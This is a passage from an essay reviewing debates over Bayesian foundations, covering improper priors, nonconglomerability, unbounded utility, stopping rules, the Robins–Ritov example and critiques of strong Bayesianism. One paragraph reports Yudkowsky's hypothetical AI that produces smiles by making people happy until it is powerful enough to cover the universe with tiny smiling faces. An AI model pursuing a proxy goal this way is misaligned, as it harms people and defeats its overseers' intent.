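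Probability limits seem to be rare. They exist when someone is ignorant only of a quantity's location or its scale. (If Ann and Bob replace the uniform prior for φ with one proportional to 1/φ, the power in Ann's formula drops from 3 to 2 and they agree.) For many problems with several related variables, the priors that are supposed to represent ignorance appear to have no probability limits. This is a serious problem for Jaynes's hope of finding a correct prior for every state of ignorance, though not for a Bayesian with a proper prior.

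Some statisticians use improper priors without treating them as limits. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2018) uses axioms that Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1955, which allow the total weight to be infinite and give probabilities only within regions of finite weight. Suppose events happen at an unknown rate λ per hour, the prior is 1/λ, and an hour passes without an event. The posterior is still improper, because rates near zero still have infinite weight, but it is informative. Rates from 1 to 2 started with the same weight as rates from 2 to 4, and now have nearly four times as much. So an improper prior that isn't treated as a limit is not always a mistake, provided it is used only for probabilities that the axioms define.

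### Nonconglomerability and countable additivity

Another way to spread belief evenly over an infinite range is to keep the total at 1 and give up countable additivity. Under a uniform distribution over the positive integers, each integer has probability 0, but the whole set has probability 1. De Finetti accepted such distributions, and so did Leonard Savage, who derived probability from axioms about preference. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage knew of no argument that required countable additivity.

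The drawback is nonconglomerability, which de Finetti himself discovered in 1930. Suppose someone picks a positive integer in this way, so that the probability of an even number is 1/2. Now sort the integers into groups of two odd numbers and one even number: {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6} and so on. Every integer belongs to exactly one group, and within each group the probability of an even number is 1/3. So a person whose credence in an even number is 1/2 knows that it will fall to 1/3 when they learn the group, whichever group it is. If each group had two even numbers and one odd number, their credence would rise to 2/3 instead.

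Countable additivity rules this out for any countable set of exclusive and exhaustive cases B₁, B₂, …, each with positive probability:

P(A) = P(A and B₁) + P(A and B₂) + … = P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + P(A | B₂)P(B₂) + …

The weights P(B₁), P(B₂), … add up to 1, so P(A) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities and can't lie outside their range. In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2012) gives essentially this proof and calls nonconglomerability pathological. In the integer example every weight is 0, and the equation fails.

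In 1984, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved a converse, that any probability that is finitely but not countably additive is nonconglomerable for some countable set of cases. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) links such failures to Dutch books. In the integer example, the person pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is even. Once they learn the group, they value the ticket at 33 cents and sell it back at that price, losing 17 cents whatever the number is. The bookmaker needs an offer ready for each of infinitely many groups, but only one of those offers takes effect, so the loss doesn't depend on ever-growing stakes the way it does with McGee's bets.

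Jaynes's policy of starting with finite sets explains the example. Among the integers from 1 to 12, three groups are complete, and each is one-third even. But 8, 10 and 12 belong to groups whose odd members are all greater than 12, so a number drawn from the part of those groups within the range is certain to be even. Averaged over all 12 integers, the probability of an even number is 1/2. The infinite version has no incomplete groups, just as Jaynes's infinite array has no rows near the top.

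People still disagree about whether nonconglomerability is a mistake. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) calls it absurd and would reject any system that allows it. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) argues against ruling it out in advance, because natural judgments can be consistent and still be nonconglomerable. Some prediction rules are also nonconglomerable, such as Bruce Hill's rule that the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between earlier ones, counting the open ranges at both ends.

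### When the cases are uncountable

Countable additivity helps only when the cases can be listed one after another. In *Nonconglomerability for countably additive measures that are not κ-additive* (2016), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extended their theorem to larger infinities. Roughly, if a probability doesn't add up properly over collections of κ events, where κ is some uncountable size, its conditional probabilities are nonconglomerable for some set of at most κ cases. The theorem needs technical assumptions about κ and about which sets have probabilities.

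The theorem applies to very ordinary distributions. If a number between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, each single number has probability 0 but the whole range has probability 1. This distribution is countably additive, but the theorem implies that some set of cases still causes trouble.

An old puzzle about the globe is an example of such trouble. Suppose a point on the Earth's surface is chosen at random, with equal areas equally likely. Half the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability that the point is there is 1/2. Then someone learns which meridian the point is on. If equal lengths of that meridian are equally likely, the probability is 60 degrees out of 180, or 1/3, whichever meridian it is.

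Jaynes answered by replacing the meridian with a thin strip and letting its width shrink. A strip between two neighbouring meridians is widest at the equator, like a segment of an orange, so points near the equator are more likely and the probability is 1/2. But a strip of constant width around the same line gives 1/3. In the standard theory, too, the probability given a line depends on the family of cases the line belongs to.

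Jaynes's policy therefore removes the contradiction, but "the probability given that the point is on this meridian" no longer has a single value. Anyone who wants a single value, as de Finetti did, has to accept nonconglomerability. The result also weakens the usual reason for demanding countable additivity. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) discusses the worry that such reasons also support complete additivity, which requires any union of events with probability 0, however many there are, to have probability 0. Complete additivity would rule out the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the bell curve as well.

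### The two St. Petersburg tickets

Research on unbounded utility since 2008 has found a similar mismatch between preferences before and after learning something. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The possible payouts on the first *n* tosses contribute *n* dollars to the ticket's expected value, so Lin values the ticket above any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay a finite sum.

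Someone across town offers Lin $100 plus another ticket of the same kind, based on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16, so the swap would give her $116. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more than that to her, so she refuses and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid.

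Yudkowsky replied to McGee that no plan was best, so a rational person could stop after some large number of bets. That doesn't help Lin, who faces only two choices and could have stayed at home. Arntzenius and colleagues reply instead that each of her choices is rational when she makes it, and that she merely can't control her later self. Russell and Isaacs object that this would also excuse people who lose money through inconsistent choices in finite cases.

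Lin breaks what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies to any countable set of exclusive and exhaustive cases with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall. Given any result for her own ticket, Lin prefers the other ticket, and given any result for the other ticket, she prefers her own, but she can't prefer each ticket to the other overall. The principle does for preferences what conglomerability does for probabilities. Savage's version, for finitely many cases, is a central part of standard decision theory.

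### An impossibility result

In 2022, Paul Christiano published a short proof of a related conflict on LessWrong, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. It has three premises:

1. **Antisymmetry.** Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. More precisely, each outcome is worse than a 50% chance of the next one, with some fixed baseline otherwise.
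3. **Dominance.** If every lottery in a list is replaced with a better one, and the probabilities of getting each stay the same, the whole mixture improves. This holds even for infinite lists.

Suppose the baseline is worth 0 and the outcomes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Consider this lottery:

| Probability | Prize | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Coin toss for 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | Coin toss for 0 or 3 |
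| 1/8 | 3 | Coin toss for 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | Coin toss for 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Dominance implies that making all the replacements improves the lottery. But afterward the probability of 0 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the probability of 1 is 1/4, the probability of 3 is 1/8, and so on. These are the original probabilities, so Dominance implies that the original lottery is better than itself.

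This case also depends on infinity. If the table stopped at any row, the last replacement would introduce a larger prize and the lottery would improve. Jaynes could reject the infinite lottery on those grounds, but Yudkowsky can't do so as easily, because he agreed in *Trust in Bayes* to consider infinite games.

A defender of unbounded utility who accepts such lotteries has to give up Dominance for infinite lists. Christiano shows that a weaker principle also fails, namely that a mixture of bad lotteries is bad and a mixture of good lotteries is good. Suppose a lottery's outcomes have values 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair each good outcome with the bad one after it, every pair is worse than nothing, so the lottery is bad. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair each bad outcome with the good one after it, every part is better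 than nothing, so the same lottery is good.

Several readers preferred to restrict the lotteries. One suggested that unbounded utility is harmless if extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. Christiano replied that anyone who takes unbounded utility seriously should give the St. Petersburg game at least a small probability, which makes expected utility infinite. He suggested that a committed defender of unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty in decisions, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

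Larger number systems don't avoid the choice. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns infinite expected values using the hyperreals, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has an infinite value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω, so a doubled prize can count as twice as good even when both expectations are infinite. But Christiano's proof works whatever kind of numbers utilities are, so a ranking by hyperreal values must violate Dominance if it covers his lottery. Some alternating sums also have no definite sign. In Ord's system, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either positive or negative infinity of a particular size, depending on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals.

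### The cost of a bound

If utility has an upper and a lower bound, all these problems with infinite lotteries disappear, because every expected value is then finite and regrouping the outcomes can't change it. Lin would put a finite price on her ticket, and she would swap it for the other ticket if that ticket's result were good enough.

The problem with bounding utility appears in finite cases, which is Ord's main complaint. Suppose someone's utility runs from 0 to 1 and their life so far guarantees them 0.999. They would refuse a 0.2% risk of falling to 0 in return for *any* improvement, however large and however many people it helped, because the gamble would be worth at most 0.998. McGee, who favours a bound for Dutch book reasons, admits that it looks unreasonable over long periods, since a thousand years of perfect happiness, if far enough in the future, would have to matter less than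 a chocolate bar today.

Russell and Isaacs show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle requires something slightly weaker than a bound on utility. Under the principle, a person may still think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and use the chance of the park only to break ties. The principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline.

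That still rules out an attitude many people would find sensible. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, but they think the arguments against such preferences are among the best in decision theory, and they say they are unsure what to think.

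## Objections from frequentists and from critics of Bayes as a universal standard

Most frequentist objections concern how often a method leads people into error, not infinity. Strict Bayesians do not judge an inference by that error rate. *Beautiful Probability* opens with an example of this difference, which Yudkowsky took from Jaynes.

### Seventy cures in a hundred patients

Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided in advance to stop after 100 patients. The other, who has staked his reputation on the treatment, decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients, with 70 cures.

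If the cure rate is θ, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability θ<sup>70</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>30</sup>. The stopping plan affects which sequences can end a trial, but this multiplies the likelihood of every θ by the same number. Both sets of data therefore favour a rate of 70% over a rate of 60% by the same ratio:

(0.7/0.6)<sup>70</sup> × (0.3/0.4)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 8.7

Yudkowsky concludes that the two researchers have the same evidence and should reach the same posterior. He finds it absurd that the strength of an experiment's evidence could depend on the experimenter's private thoughts.

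Significance tests give the two researchers different results. If the true cure rate is 60%, the first researcher has about a 2.5% chance of seeing 70 or more cures, which is low enough to count as significant by the usual standard. The second researcher's p-value depends on what he would have done if the results had been worse. Suppose he checks after every patient and stops once the cures are two standard deviations above what a 60% rate predicts. Even if the treatment cures exactly 60%, random fluctuation will eventually carry the count past that line with probability 1, and he will announce a success, although he may need an enormous number of patients to get there. Frequentists care about the plan because it determines how often researchers who follow it will mislead people.

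Bayesians can fairly reply that the trick doesn't work on likelihood ratios. If the true rate is 60%, the chance that the ratio in favour of 70% ever reaches 8.7 is at most 1/8.7, or about 11%, however long the researcher continues. More generally, nobody can design an experiment that they expect, on average, to raise their own credence in a hypothesis. *vae's Shortform*, a statistician's summary of Yudkowsky's views, quotes him as calling the abuses that p-values are meant to prevent "flatly mathematically impossible" for a Bayesian.

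That claim is slightly too strong. Someone whose prior is spread smoothly over all cure rates can report an interval that they believe, with 95% credence, contains the true rate. The second researcher can keep testing patients until this interval excludes 60%, even if 60% is the true rate. The Bayesian can answer that a smooth prior gave no credence to a rate of exactly 60%, and that such intervals still contain the true rate 95% of the time on average over the prior. But frequentists want a guarantee that holds for each possible cure rate. Much of the later argument is about whether doing well on average over one's own prior is enough.

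### Steinhardt's defence of frequentism

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who once thought that everything should have a Bayesian explanation, argues the frequentist side in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), published on LessWrong. He answers the Dutch book argument by saying that he would rather match reality than be internally consistent. He imagines a trader who is about to run a program that will make thousands of dollars when someone rushes in and insists on adding a check that no subset of the trades loses money. The check would slow the program down and take time that the trader could put to better use.

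Steinhardt also discusses the complete class theorem, by which, roughly and under certain technical conditions, for any non-Bayesian decision rule some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. He objects that the theorem doesn't identify a good Bayesian rule, and many of them are terrible. For example, always estimating the cure rate at 50%, whatever the data, is a Bayesian rule for someone who was certain beforehand that the rate is 50%. No other rule does at least as well in every world, because this one has no error when the rate is exactly 50%. But if the rate is 80%, its squared error is 0.09, whereas using the observed fraction of cures in 100 patients as the estimate gives an average squared error of 0.0016.

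Frequentists can choose among rules, for example by picking the one whose worst case is least bad. Steinhardt's favourite method is online learning, which he explains with a bettor who sees other people's bets before each horse race. The bettor's regret is the bettor's total loss minus the lowest total loss among those other people.

A standard method starts by giving every adviser equal weight. After each race, it shrinks each adviser's weight according to how much their bet lost. The bettor then divides the next stake among the advisers' bets in proportion to the weights. If each loss is between 0 and 1 and the rate of shrinking is suitable, the regret after *T* races with *N* advisers is at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2). With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, that is about 322, or 0.03 per race. The bound holds even if an enemy fixes the races.

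The guarantee is only relative, since a bettor with a billion hopeless advisers will also do badly, but it doesn't require any adviser to have a correct theory of horse racing. Steinhardt contrasts this with the Bayesian guarantee that a method will do at least as well as any other *if* the data were generated from the prior. A speaker in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* likewise says that frequentism replaces the question "how should I think?" with the question of what an algorithm can deliver.

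Steinhardt points out that shrinking the advisers' weights is the same as applying Bayes's rule if each adviser's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. For other kinds of loss, the method differs from Bayes's rule.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Bayesianism is a "background epistemology", not a collection of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there is supposed to be a Bayesian explanation of why. He applied this to another of Steinhardt's examples, in which the task is to find a few nonzero weights among many zeros. An exact Bayesian search would take far too long, but a standard frequentist algorithm almost always finds the weights. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that one algorithm was better than another at finding the answer that Bayes defines.

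Yudkowsky also doubted that guarantees like the one for horse races would help with the problem he cared about most. He imagined an AI that learns to produce smiles and does so by making people happy, until it is powerful enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces. Its earlier good behavior would not prevent this. Steinhardt suggested giving the AI the option of asking its programmers, at a small fixed penalty, and said that his sketch left about as much to work out as Yudkowsky's own proposal.

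When Steinhardt asked why everything should have a Bayesian explanation, Yudkowsky said that to change his mind, he would need to see refutations of the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem, the complete class theorem and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on preferences. He would also need to see a rival theory survive the same scrutiny. In his view, a method that inherently leads to Dutch books must be giving some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power.

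He admitted he understood the complete class theorem least. He could imagine dismissing it if the superior Bayesian rule were like advice to buy the winning lottery ticket, which is excellent but impossible to follow. Another commenter replied that the rule is already like that.

A commenter supplied Halpern's counterexample to Cox's theorem, but Steinhardt himself accepted that the theorems were true and denied that they established much. Someone who holds that view has no reason to look for a mistake in the proofs.

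Yudkowsky's other request was fairer. He wanted a case in which the rules give the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. Critics had written at length about nonconglomerability, he said, and Jaynes had shown that it came from misusing limits. (The puzzle about the globe suggests that this conclusion was too hasty.) Yudkowsky argued that if there were a well-known problem that Bayesian epistemology couldn't handle, there ought to be a standard reference for it.

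### The Robins–Ritov example

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a candidate counterexample in 1997. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simpler version, in which researchers want to know the average outcome but see only some people's outcomes. They set the probability of seeing each person's outcome, so they know it exactly.

Suppose the researchers want the overall cure rate for 100 patients in two equal groups:

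| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Known probability of answering | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected answers | 45 | 5 |
| True cure rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected cures among the answers | 9 | 4 |
| Cures divided by the probability of answering | 10 | 40 |

The true overall cure rate is 0.5. The raw average is 13 cures in 50 answers, or 0.26, which is far too low because the group with the worse results answered more often. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each observed cure by the probability of observing it. Each cure in group B counts as ten, one for the patient who answered and nine for similar patients who didn't. The weighted total is 50 cures among 100 patients, or 0.5.

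Bayesians can handle this case by estimating the rate in each group separately and averaging the two, without using the probabilities of answering. The difficulty arises when there are far more groups than observations. Robins and Wasserman give the example of 1,000 people described by 100,000 variables, where hardly anyone shares a description.

Suppose a population is divided into a million equally large groups, and 1,000 patients, each from a different group, are asked whether they were cured. A Bayesian treats the groups' cure rates as independent, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If all 1,000 patients report that they were cured, the expected cure rate in each of their groups rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The other 999,000 groups stay at 1/2, so the estimate for the whole population rises only from 0.5 to about 0.5002. The prior seemed uninformative about each group, but it made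 an overall rate between 0.499 and 0.501 almost certain from the start.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator avoids this problem. As long as the probabilities of answering stay above some fixed minimum, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* patients, however many groups there are. Robins and Ritov proved that no similar guarantee holds for any estimator that ignores those probabilities. However large the sample, such an estimator will not be close to the truth for some possible patterns of cure rates.

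A Bayesian normally ignores the probabilities of answering. They are known constants, so they multiply the likelihood of every hypothesis about cure rates by the same number and cancel, as the stopping plan did. The exception is a prior under which the cure rates depend on the probabilities of answering. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) states the theorem that no Bayesian estimator is uniformly consistent without such a prior.

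Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, argue that an honest Bayesian's prior for disease risk often would not depend on patients' probabilities of being sampled. In their example, an insurance company wants to predict heart attacks from 300 risk factors. Its data come from a general epidemiologist who deliberately included more of the patients he thought were at high risk. The company hires the world's leading heart expert to analyse the data. She has nothing to learn about hearts from the epidemiologist's guesses, so finding out the sampling probabilities doesn't change her beliefs about the risks, and her posterior can't depend on them.

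### Bayesian answers to the example

Several Bayesians have proposed solutions, and Datta and Polson (2026) compare the main ones in *Inverse Probability Weighting*. In 2010, Li proposed dropping the assumption that the groups are independent and giving their cure rates a common unknown average, so that results in one group inform the estimates for the others. The overall estimate is then close to the raw average of the observed outcomes. In simulations with 1,000 groups and 100 patients, where the cure rates were unrelated to the probabilities of answering, Li's estimator had about a fifth of the mean squared error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

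But it fails when the two are related. In the table above, Li's formula with a uniform prior gives 14/52, or 0.27, and more data would bring it to 0.26 instead of 0.5. Datta and Polson cite Linero's warning that such priors look harmless but amount to assuming in advance that there is hardly any selection bias.

The economist Christopher Sims and the statistician J. K. Ghosh suggested sorting people by their probability of answering and estimating a separate cure rate for each range. This reduces a million groups to a manageable number, and in the example it recovers 0.5. In Datta and Polson's simulation with related rates, a version of Ghosh's method had the smallest error of the four methods they tried.

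Robins and Wasserman accept that a Bayesian can get good answers in this way. They call it "frequentist pursuit", because they see no reason to choose such a prior except that it imitates the frequentist estimator. "There is nothing wrong with it," they write, "but why bother?" This seems a little harsh, since anyone who suspects that sicker patients answer less often has an ordinary reason to choose a prior that connects sickness with response. They would reply that the heart expert has no such reason and needs the connection anyway.

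The frequentist estimator can also go badly wrong. Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, in which a circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with a 99/100 chance of Sambo and the remaining 1/100 shared equally among the other 49. If Sambo is chosen, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the biggest, is chosen, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average out to the right total, but each one is absurdly far from it.

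The Robins–Ritov example doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's request, because someone with a well-calibrated prior would still do best on average over the cases that prior describes. Looking for an illegal limit doesn't help, though, since the version with a million groups involves no infinity. The example mainly shows how hard it is to write down a well-calibrated prior. In a million dimensions, priors that look neutral can put nearly all their probability on a narrow range of values for the one number that matters.

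*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, by a statistician who had been a "hardcore Bayesian", describes a survey in which 80 of 100 patients survive. A natural prior over how survival depends on thousands of genes keeps the estimated average survival rate near 0.5. Giving the average its own uniform prior fixes this, but a question about patients with some complicated combination of genes then needs another fix. A frequentist can count the survivors in the relevant subgroup each time. The author gave up hope of finding a single prior that would handle every such question.

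### Strong Bayesianism

Yudkowsky's larger claim goes well beyond statistics. nostalgebraist (2017), a pseudonymous blogger, distinguishes weak Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tools, from strong Bayesianism, the view that they are the one correct way to do science and inductive reasoning in general. nostalgebraist thinks the weak view may be true but the strong view is "dead wrong".

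The main objection is that Bayes's rule needs a complete list of hypotheses and all the logical relations between them, and people have neither. Someone might assign a 98% probability to both "California will be a US state in 2100" and "the US will exist in 2100" without noticing that the first implies the second and so can't be more probable.

A commenter replied that noticing the implication is just more evidence. If the two statements start out independent, one can delete the case where California is a state and the US doesn't exist, then rescale. The credences become 97.96% for California and 99.96% for the US, so the implied statement is now the more probable one. nostalgebraist tried the same procedure on longer chains, in which each statement implies the next and all start at 70%. The last statement rises to 95% with three statements, 99% with five and 99.99% with ten, although nobody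 has learned anything about the world. The commenter answered that a person who is shown such a chain should consider that someone may have selected it to mislead them. That is sensible, but people also come up with chains of implications on their own.

nostalgebraist accepts that Bayes would be the right standard for anyone who was handed the complete list. But making the list costs time and effort, and whether to make it is itself a decision. Limited computing power is therefore part of the problem that a theory of reasoning has to solve.

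Other critics doubt that the Bayesian ideal is useful even as something to aim at. Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) compares it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. Blockhead could behave perfectly for a million years, and studying it would teach us almost nothing about thinking. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is similar, because it simulates every possible universe and checks which ones fit the evidence.

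In the same post, a character named Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her credences to more decimal places and stop testing her ideas with advance predictions, since an ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from them. Each time, her Bayesian friend Bob tells her to use common sense instead. Ngo concludes that good habits such as checking base rates should be judged on their own merits. A commenter on the post, originally titled *Against bayesianism*, recalled that an earlier LessWrong discussion of the writer David Chapman had reached much the same conclusion, that the site's practical advice was excellent and nobody needed the Bayesian framework to understand it.

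Another commenter had found the framework useful at work. While reading the code of a large company's spelling and grammar checker, they realised that one part was multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason they could see. Looking into the difference, they discovered that the company had been testing the program partly on its training data. Any statistician would have recognised this mistake, but Bayes's rule helped the commenter find it. Performance improved once they fixed it.

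Chapman has a more basic objection to Jaynes's idea of probability as extended logic. As a commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* summarises it, probability extends the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't solve problems in the richer logic of "all" and "some". If so, even unlimited computing power wouldn't make Bayes a complete theory of reasoning.

Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, questions whether credences in true-or-false statements are the right starting point. "The Earth is a sphere" is roughly true, but all points on a sphere are exactly the same distance from its centre, so the statement implies that there are no mountains. Ngo would rather judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, and would use Bayes only when someone already has all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is right. On this view, most scientific work consists of building the models.

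A commenter replied that a Bayesian can handle approximation by stating the size of the error. For example, it is true that every point on the Earth's surface is within 25 kilometres of a certain sphere, and a Bayesian can have a credence in that claim. The commenter agreed that Bayes offers little help in building models, but didn't think it hinders building them. The reply seems right about the sphere, but it doesn't answer Ngo's complaint that a theory of ideal reasoning leaves out most of the reasoning.

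### Laws, tools and calibration

Yudkowsky's fullest defence is *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), which quotes a Twitter discussion with Chapman. Chapman describes rationality as a bag of tricks and wonders whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet. Yudkowsky answers that every maze with a way through has a shortest path, even if a person inside can't find it and would do better to keep one hand on the wall. Someone who knows that a shortest path exists still doesn't know which way to turn, but they do know that they could improve, and they might be inspired to make a map. Likewise, he argues, no other update has a higher expected score than the Bayesian one, whether or not anyone can calculate it. He adds that people are better off if they can think in terms of both laws and tools.

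This deals well with the complaint that nobody can be an ideal Bayesian. But vae identifies a weakness in the comparison. The expected score is an average over the reasoner's own prior, so the best update depends on what the person believed beforehand, whereas a maze's shortest path is the same for everyone. If those beliefs were badly wrong, an update with the highest expected score can still leave the person far from the truth.

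The central objection in *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) is that an ideal reasoner should be calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Every Bayesian expects to be calibrated, including those who are hopelessly wrong. Suppose someone has a normal prior for a quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and measures it with a normal error that also has standard deviation 1. Their 95% interval is half the measurement, plus or minus 1.39. If the true value is 4, that interval contains it only 11% of the time. The usual frequentist interval, the measurement plus or minus 1.96, contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

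The Bayesian interval is narrower, however, and the prior gave only about a 1 in 30,000 chance to values of 4 or more. If the prior was reasonable, the bad case will almost never arise. A commenter asked why a prior that included everything a person knew would be so far off. The author replied that no theorem rules this out, and that frequentist methods can provide calibration without assuming it won't happen.

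The post also discusses consistency, which means getting closer to the truth as data accumulate. In simple problems, a Bayesian who gives the truth positive prior probability will converge on it. In problems with infinitely many unknowns, a theorem of Joseph Doob's guarantees consistency except in a set of cases to which the prior assigns probability zero, and that set can be large. Carefully chosen priors are consistent, but choosing a prior because it leads to the truth, rather than because one believes it, means adopting a frequentist standard.

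The author expects Bayesians to object to the infinities and replies that removing them changes little. A method that never reaches the truth in the infinite case will take impractically long to get near it in a large enough finite case, such as the one with a million groups. This challenges *Trust in Bayes* more seriously than most of the paradoxes do, because taking the limit properly doesn't remove the problem.

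The author also disagrees with Yudkowsky about linear regression, which Yudkowsky had explained as Bayes with a uniform prior. A uniform prior over all possible lines is improper, and no proper prior gives exactly the same estimates. The author therefore thinks the Bayesian method approximates regression, rather than the reverse. A commenter replied that a very wide proper prior comes close enough for any realistic purpose.

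The lasso, a popular form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, may be a better test. Its answer is the most probable set of coefficients under a certain prior, which looks like the kind of hidden Bayesian structure Yudkowsky expects to find. vae quotes Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, who thinks the comparison offers some insight but can mislead. With many coefficients, the most probable set is usually a poor summary of the posterior, and some of the lasso's most useful properties come from reporting that one point instead of the whole distribution. So although the lasso has a Bayesian description, that description doesn't explain why it works.
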